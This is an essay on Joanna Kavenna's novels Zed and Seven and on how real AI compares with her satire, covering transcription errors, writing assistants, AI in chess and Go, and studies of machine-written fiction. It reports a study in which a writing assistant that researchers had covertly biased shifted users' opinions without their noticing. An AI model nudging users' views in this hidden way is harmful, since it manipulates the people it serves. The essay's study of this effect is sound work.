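Bigman's 2019 AI transcript contained lines such as "you'll the gilded finally crease". Slowing the audio to 0.6 times normal speed helped only a little. Bigman called Bespoke, like her transcript, "a total failure", and read the novel as being about a machine that could not understand language.

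That part of the satire is out of date. The language models of 2026 can explain a pun, follow a sarcastic remark and ask which of two meanings a person intended. Software can also transcribe a clear conversation between two people with few mistakes. Kavenna's joke that an overloaded AI would sound "like robots who've read too much Joyce" was a good one in 2019, but it no longer describes the leading systems.

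These systems succeeded by doing the opposite of what Beetle does. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which it adjusts to reflect the surrounding words. "Bank" therefore gets different numbers in a sentence about a river than in one about a loan. The model learns these adjustments from enormous amounts of ordinary writing, including its idioms and ambiguities. Kavenna was right that words carry associations and that a language without them would be useless. But those associations turned out to have patterns that mathematics could capture, so her reason for Bespoke's failure helps explain why language models work.

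Better software can make the remaining errors harder to see. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues reported that Whisper, OpenAI's transcription system, produced whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said in about 1% of the audio clips they tested. Bigman knew at once that her transcript was wrong, but a reader might easily believe a made-up sentence that reads fluently.

### Uniform phrasing and suggested words

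Language models in 2026 tend to produce similar answers, although they don't write in Bespoke. In *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study, Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". The answers were clear, but a novelist might well object to getting the same two ideas from 25 models.

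This sameness can spread to what people write. In an experiment published in 2025 by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha, 118 people from India and the United States wrote short pieces about subjects such as food and festivals, some of them with an AI program that suggested how to finish their sentences. Although they could ignore every suggestion, the Indian participants who had the program wrote more like the Americans, and their descriptions of their own culture lost some of their detail.

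Kavenna had imagined something very similar. In a passage of *Zed* that Prikryl quoted to her, Beetle devices correct what people type into Bespoke unless they "insist otherwise with each word". The passage combines her arguments about choice and language, because Beetle changes what people say by making it slower to use their own words. Real writing assistants are usually far easier to refuse, and many people like the help.

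Suggestions can also affect what people think. In a 2026 study, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked more than 2,500 people to write about public questions such as the death penalty and fracking. Some had an assistant that the researchers had secretly set to favour one side. These participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's position, and most didn't notice its bias. Warning them about it, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. Because the researchers slanted the assistant on purpose and asked for opinions soon afterwards, the study doesn't show how long such changes last or how often commercial products cause them.

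## What she thinks literature can do in an age of AI

Kavenna thinks a strange world needs strange writing, and she applies this view to more than her satire. In the Literary Hub exchange, she counted both *Zed* and *Inglorious*, whose grieving heroine wanders around London, as realism. Novelists have long argued about what counts as realism. On her walk with Bigman, Kavenna retold the quarrel in which Arnold Bennett complained that Virginia Woolf couldn't make real characters. In her version, Woolf answers, "Who are you, Arnold Bennett, to tell me what reality is?"

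Woolf made her case in "Mr Bennett and Mrs Brown" (1924), where she imagines an old woman in a railway carriage. She complains that novelists like Bennett would describe the woman's house and its rent, and hope readers could deduce the woman from them. A company that builds a profile from someone's address and purchases works in much the same way. Kavenna doesn't draw the comparison, but it fits her argument, as do the poor forecasts in the Fragile Families Challenge.

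Her other reason for writing strangely is that people stop noticing what they see every day. She likes absurd satire because its "logical illogic" serves to "defamiliarize the things around us". The Russian critic Viktor Shklovsky made this idea famous in 1917, when he argued that habit dulls perception and art restores it. In *Zed*, a woman who is sick of being told to relax throws her BeetleBand across the room. The wristband cries "Ouch!" and asks whether she needs a doctor. In 2018, the year before the novel came out, Apple began selling a watch that detects hard falls and offers to call for help. The fictional device is close to the real one, and a reader who laughs at the BeetleBand may look differently at the watch.

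Exaggeration can also have the opposite effect, because a real company that only records where its customers go may seem mild next to Beetle, which runs nearly everything.

### The delivery robots of Milton Keynes

Kavenna wrote about real machines for New York magazine and did not need to exaggerate. According to the summary of Intelligencer's *The Droids Taking Over One of England's Strangest Towns*, the article describes a visit to Milton Keynes, prompted by a friend's alarm, to see the small wheeled robots that carry groceries along its wide footpaths. The robots thank people who help them. Ahti Heinla, who co-founded their maker, Starship Technologies, had earlier led a team in a NASA contest to build a robot that could collect samples from Mars and the moon. A robot with those origins now delivers milk, and Kavenna has this sort of fact in mind when she calls reality weird.

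Starship also deals with surprises more sensibly than Beetle does. Its representative told a UK Parliament committee that the robots are "99% autonomous", and that a person can help remotely when a robot meets "a novel situation". In *Zed*'s terms, the company expects some Zed and pays people to deal with it. The representative also said a company can't turn up in a new area and tell people to "get used to it". This might be less useful to a satirist than Beetle's arrogance, but it is a fair example of a firm automating a job without claiming to foresee everything.

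### Fiction when politicians lie

Near the end of the 2019 exchange, Kavenna wrote that politicians such as Trump and Putin "lie freely" and don't care whether anyone catches them, and that their lies, repeated often enough, "create realities". She asked Prikryl whether invented stories might then count as "one more untruth".

"I hope not," she added, and named works that encourage her: *The Handmaid's Tale*, *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We*, Nikolai Gogol's "The Overcoat", Franz Kafka's *The Trial* and Chan Koonchung's *The Fat Years*. She thinks their absurdity exposes "cruel and mendacious societies". In *The Fat Years* (2009), for example, a month has vanished from public memory in a prosperous near-future China, and hardly anyone minds. Prikryl replied that fiction's status doesn't change, though readers had begun turning to it more urgently.

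A novelist can mislead readers without lying to them. The usual defence of fiction against the charge of lying goes back to Philip Sidney, who wrote in the sixteenth century that the poet "nothing affirms, and therefore never lieth". A novelist doesn't ask anyone to believe that Beetle exists, whereas a lying politician wants to be believed. But readers don't keep fiction and fact entirely apart. Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues showed in 2003 that people who read short stories containing false statements later gave some of them as answers in a general knowledge test.

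Kavenna's examples are also limited because censorship kept the books from many of the people they were about. Soviet readers could not legally buy *We* until 1988, and no publisher in mainland China has released *The Fat Years*. Censors evidently thought such books could do harm. The books could still help outsiders understand those societies, and give readers who already had doubts a way to express them.

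### Do novels predict the future?

Kavenna's Guardian essay of January 2026 ranges from Borges to Orwell and Atwood. Her website describes it as about "the novels that predicted our present", though that one line doesn't show how literally she means "predicted". She returned to the subject that year in her review of Lepore, which opens with the views of three science fiction writers. Ray Bradbury said one function of science fiction was to prevent the future, and thought Orwell had made a future less likely by imagining it so vividly. Frank Herbert said something similar. Octavia Butler argued that stories about the future are really studies of the past and its "repeating cycles".

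Butler's own work is a good example. In *Parable of the Talents* (1998), a presidential candidate promises to "make America great again", nearly the same slogan Ronald Reagan had used in 1980. Butler had noticed that the slogan worked once and could work again, though readers have often called it a prediction of Trump.

Bradbury's claim is much harder to check, because Orwell gets credit for predicting the world of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* if it arrives and for preventing it if it doesn't. There is some evidence that dystopias affect readers, though not always as their authors might wish. In experiments published in 2018, Calvert Jones and Celia Paris gave Americans extracts from stories such as *The Hunger Games*. These readers were about eight percentage points more likely than a control group to say that acts such as violent protest could be justified.

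Novelists can also influence the people who build technology. Neal Stephenson coined "metaverse" for the virtual world in *Snow Crash* (1992), and Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021. Because the company took the name from his vocabulary, this is better described as influence than prediction. Engineers didn't get the whole idea from him, since some were already selling virtual reality headsets in the 1980s. Lepore thinks technology companies have misread dystopian novels as "a set of assembly instructions", and Kavenna remarks that taking inspiration from such books is "probably not a good idea". Borges imagined an extreme case in "Tlön, Uqbar, Orbis Tertius" (1940), in which a secret society writes an encyclopaedia of an imaginary planet and people find it so attractive that they begin to remake the real world to match.

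Many apparent predictions may be luck rather than foresight or influence. People remember the novels that resemble later events and forget the rest. Luck could fill even a list like Quartz's *fiction that predicted the future*, which contrasts its 20 works with the "lucky guesses" found in any large body of speculative fiction. If 1,000 novels each contain ten specific inventions, and one invention in 500 comes true by chance, there will be 20 hits, and an editor who looks only for hits will find them very impressive.

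A fair test of foresight has to count wrong predictions too. In 2022 Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin scored old predictions by three science fiction writers, mostly from their non-fiction. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were right nearly half the time, while Robert Heinlein did far worse. So some writers may have had real foresight, but writing science fiction did not guarantee it. Nobody has scored *Zed* this way, and a fair score would leave out the devices that already existed in 2019.

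### The champion and the machine

In *Seven*, Kavenna turns from companies that predict people to machines that beat them at a game. She invented the game, which two people play with dice, pebbles, angels and dragons on a board shaped like a seven-ringed labyrinth. According to Andy Hedgecock's review, *Having fun with slippery and elusive notions*, someone persuades the supposedly unbeatable world champion to play an AI. A scandal follows, and people begin to lose their passion for the game.

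Hedgecock calls this "another erasure", because the book is full of lost things. The poet-dentist Apostolakis is searching for a Seven box that somebody gave his grandfather during the Battle of Crete in 1941. Stuart Kelly (2026), in *The serious business of games*, writes that games are "oases of meaning in an indifferent world", and recalls playing solitaire over and over during his father's heart surgery. If he is right about what games are for, a machine could spoil a game without changing its rules, by making the players feel that their efforts no longer matter.

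In her New Statesman essay *Chess is fiction's favourite metaphor* (2026), Kavenna describes an August 2025 chess tournament for language models. OpenAI's o3 beat Grok 4 in the final, while Magnus Carlsen groaned at Grok's blunders. She writes that the models are "infinitely better at chess than I'll ever be", though they sometimes make illegal moves. She says they "don't have minds", but that their use of predictive text gives "an eerie impression of 'thought'".

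Kavenna does not argue for the claim about minds. Five days after the magazine's issue date, she was a guest on the BBC's *Start the Week* with the cognitive scientist Gaurav Suri. According to Metacast's *Biology, technology and the future* (2026), Suri argues that a neural network can create a mind in humans and machines alike. The Spectator's *The Book Club* also advertised a conversation with her that month about "how AI challenges our sense of ourselves". The phrase fits *Seven*, where the machine's victory matters because of how it affects the people watching.

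Most of the essay is about novels in which players go mad, play for their lives or find that someone else controls the rules. Kavenna admires fiction about "the gaps in rule-based systems", which is a fair description of *Zed*. She rules out games for more than two players, but then mentions two books about such games and concludes that she has broken her own rules.

### What happened to chess and Go

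Kavenna's real-life example of lost passion is Lee Sedol, the South Korean Go champion. She writes that Lee "quit the game altogether" after losing to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". Lee lost by four games to one in March 2016 but did not retire until November 2019. He did blame AI, though, and in 2024 he told the New York Times that he could no longer enjoy the game. He has since designed board games of his own.

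Other players reacted differently. Fan Hui, the European champion, lost all five formal games to an earlier version of AlphaGo in 2015. He then became an adviser to the DeepMind team and said that playing the machine had improved his game.

Professional Go as a whole seems to have improved. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these new moves tended to be better. Some players were no doubt copying the machine, but Shin and colleagues found that the improvement went beyond memorised moves.

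Backgammon is a closer match for Seven because it also uses dice. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a program that learned by playing against itself, and experts changed some of their standard opening moves after studying how it played. Dice may also make losing to a program less hurtful to people's pride, because a weaker player can always win a single game with lucky throws.

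Chess has had the longest time to adjust, since Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the machines certainly didn't put people off. Chess.com reported its 100 millionth member in December 2022, though many of those accounts must be inactive. Lockdowns and online streaming helped to bring people in, and so did Netflix's 2020 adaptation of Walter Tevis's *The Queen's Gambit* (1983), one of the novels in Kavenna's essay.

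She was closer to the truth about scandal. In September 2022 Carlsen left a tournament after losing to the 19-year-old Hans Niemann, and later accused him of cheating. Niemann admitted that he had cheated online when he was younger, but denied ever cheating in person. Since a phone can now beat any grandmaster, a surprisingly good move can make people suspect cheating. AI has harmed players' trust in each other more than their interest in the game.

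The popularity of chess is not a good reason to dismiss Lee, because a game can gain millions of beginners while its best player loses his reason for playing. Lee had spent his life trying to be the strongest player there was, an ambition most people who play chess online never had.

### If a machine writes the novel

Kavenna connects games with writing through Italo Calvino's 1967 lecture "Cybernetics and Ghosts". She calls it "prescient" and says Calvino expected machines to replace writers soon, because they would "hammer out novels while beating us at chess". Orwell had already imagined a novel-writing machine in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where Julia looks after it in a department that treats books as "a commodity that had to be produced, like jam or bootlaces".

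Kavenna replies that the real game, for Calvino and the others, is life, with its fleeting triumphs and "inevitable defeat". She doesn't claim that machines can't write. She also says that language can't express "even five minutes of consciousness", but if so, that limit applies to human novelists too and can't be what separates them from a machine.

In 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked writers trained on American creative writing courses, and three leading AI systems, for passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 readers, some of them experts trained in writing, compared pairs of passages without knowing which were written by AI. When the AI systems had only instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human passages. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts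 preferred the AI passages, by a wide margin for style and a smaller one for quality. The training and writing cost a median of $81 per author.

This result seriously challenges anyone who thinks readers will always recognise and prefer human writing, but it is narrower than it sounds. A 450-word passage doesn't need a plot that holds together for 300 pages, and the model was imitating styles that people had already invented. Stronger models have appeared since, and they may be better at sustaining a long plot. But even a perfect imitation would depend on somebody having written the original books.

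In a study they described in 2025, Martin Abel and Reed Johnson had an AI write a short story in the style of the American writer Jason Brown, then told half of about 650 readers that Brown had written it. Those who knew it was by an AI rated it lower, for instance as less authentic. But when the researchers stopped the story before the end and asked readers to give up money or time to finish it, both groups gave up about the same amount. People said they valued human authorship more than their behaviour suggested, at least for one short story and a writer most of them probably didn't know.

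One experiment concerns the value of the text, which depends on what the words do for a reader, and the other concerns the value of somebody having written it. Klemperer's notes on Nazi language show the difference. If a machine produced the same notes today, word for word, they would be just as well written but worthless as testimony, because nobody would have heard the Nazis' phrases in Dresden and written them down at the risk of his life.

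Most of Kavenna's 2019 arguments for literature concern the text rather than its author. A satire that makes a reader notice a wristband would do so no matter who wrote it, and a machine-written "Overcoat" could still make readers ashamed of how they treat a poor clerk. These arguments give her no reason to prefer human authors once machines write well enough, but her remarks about life as the real game do. A novelist who writes about grief may have lost someone, and will die, as the reader will. Many readers want to hear from someone in that position, much as chess fans watch Carlsen even though their phones could beat him.

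But chess fans can usually be sure who is playing, because tournament officials scan players for hidden devices. A publisher has only the manuscript and the author's word. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, the best detection software flagged 97% of the passages that AI models wrote from instructions alone, but only 3% of those by the specially trained models.
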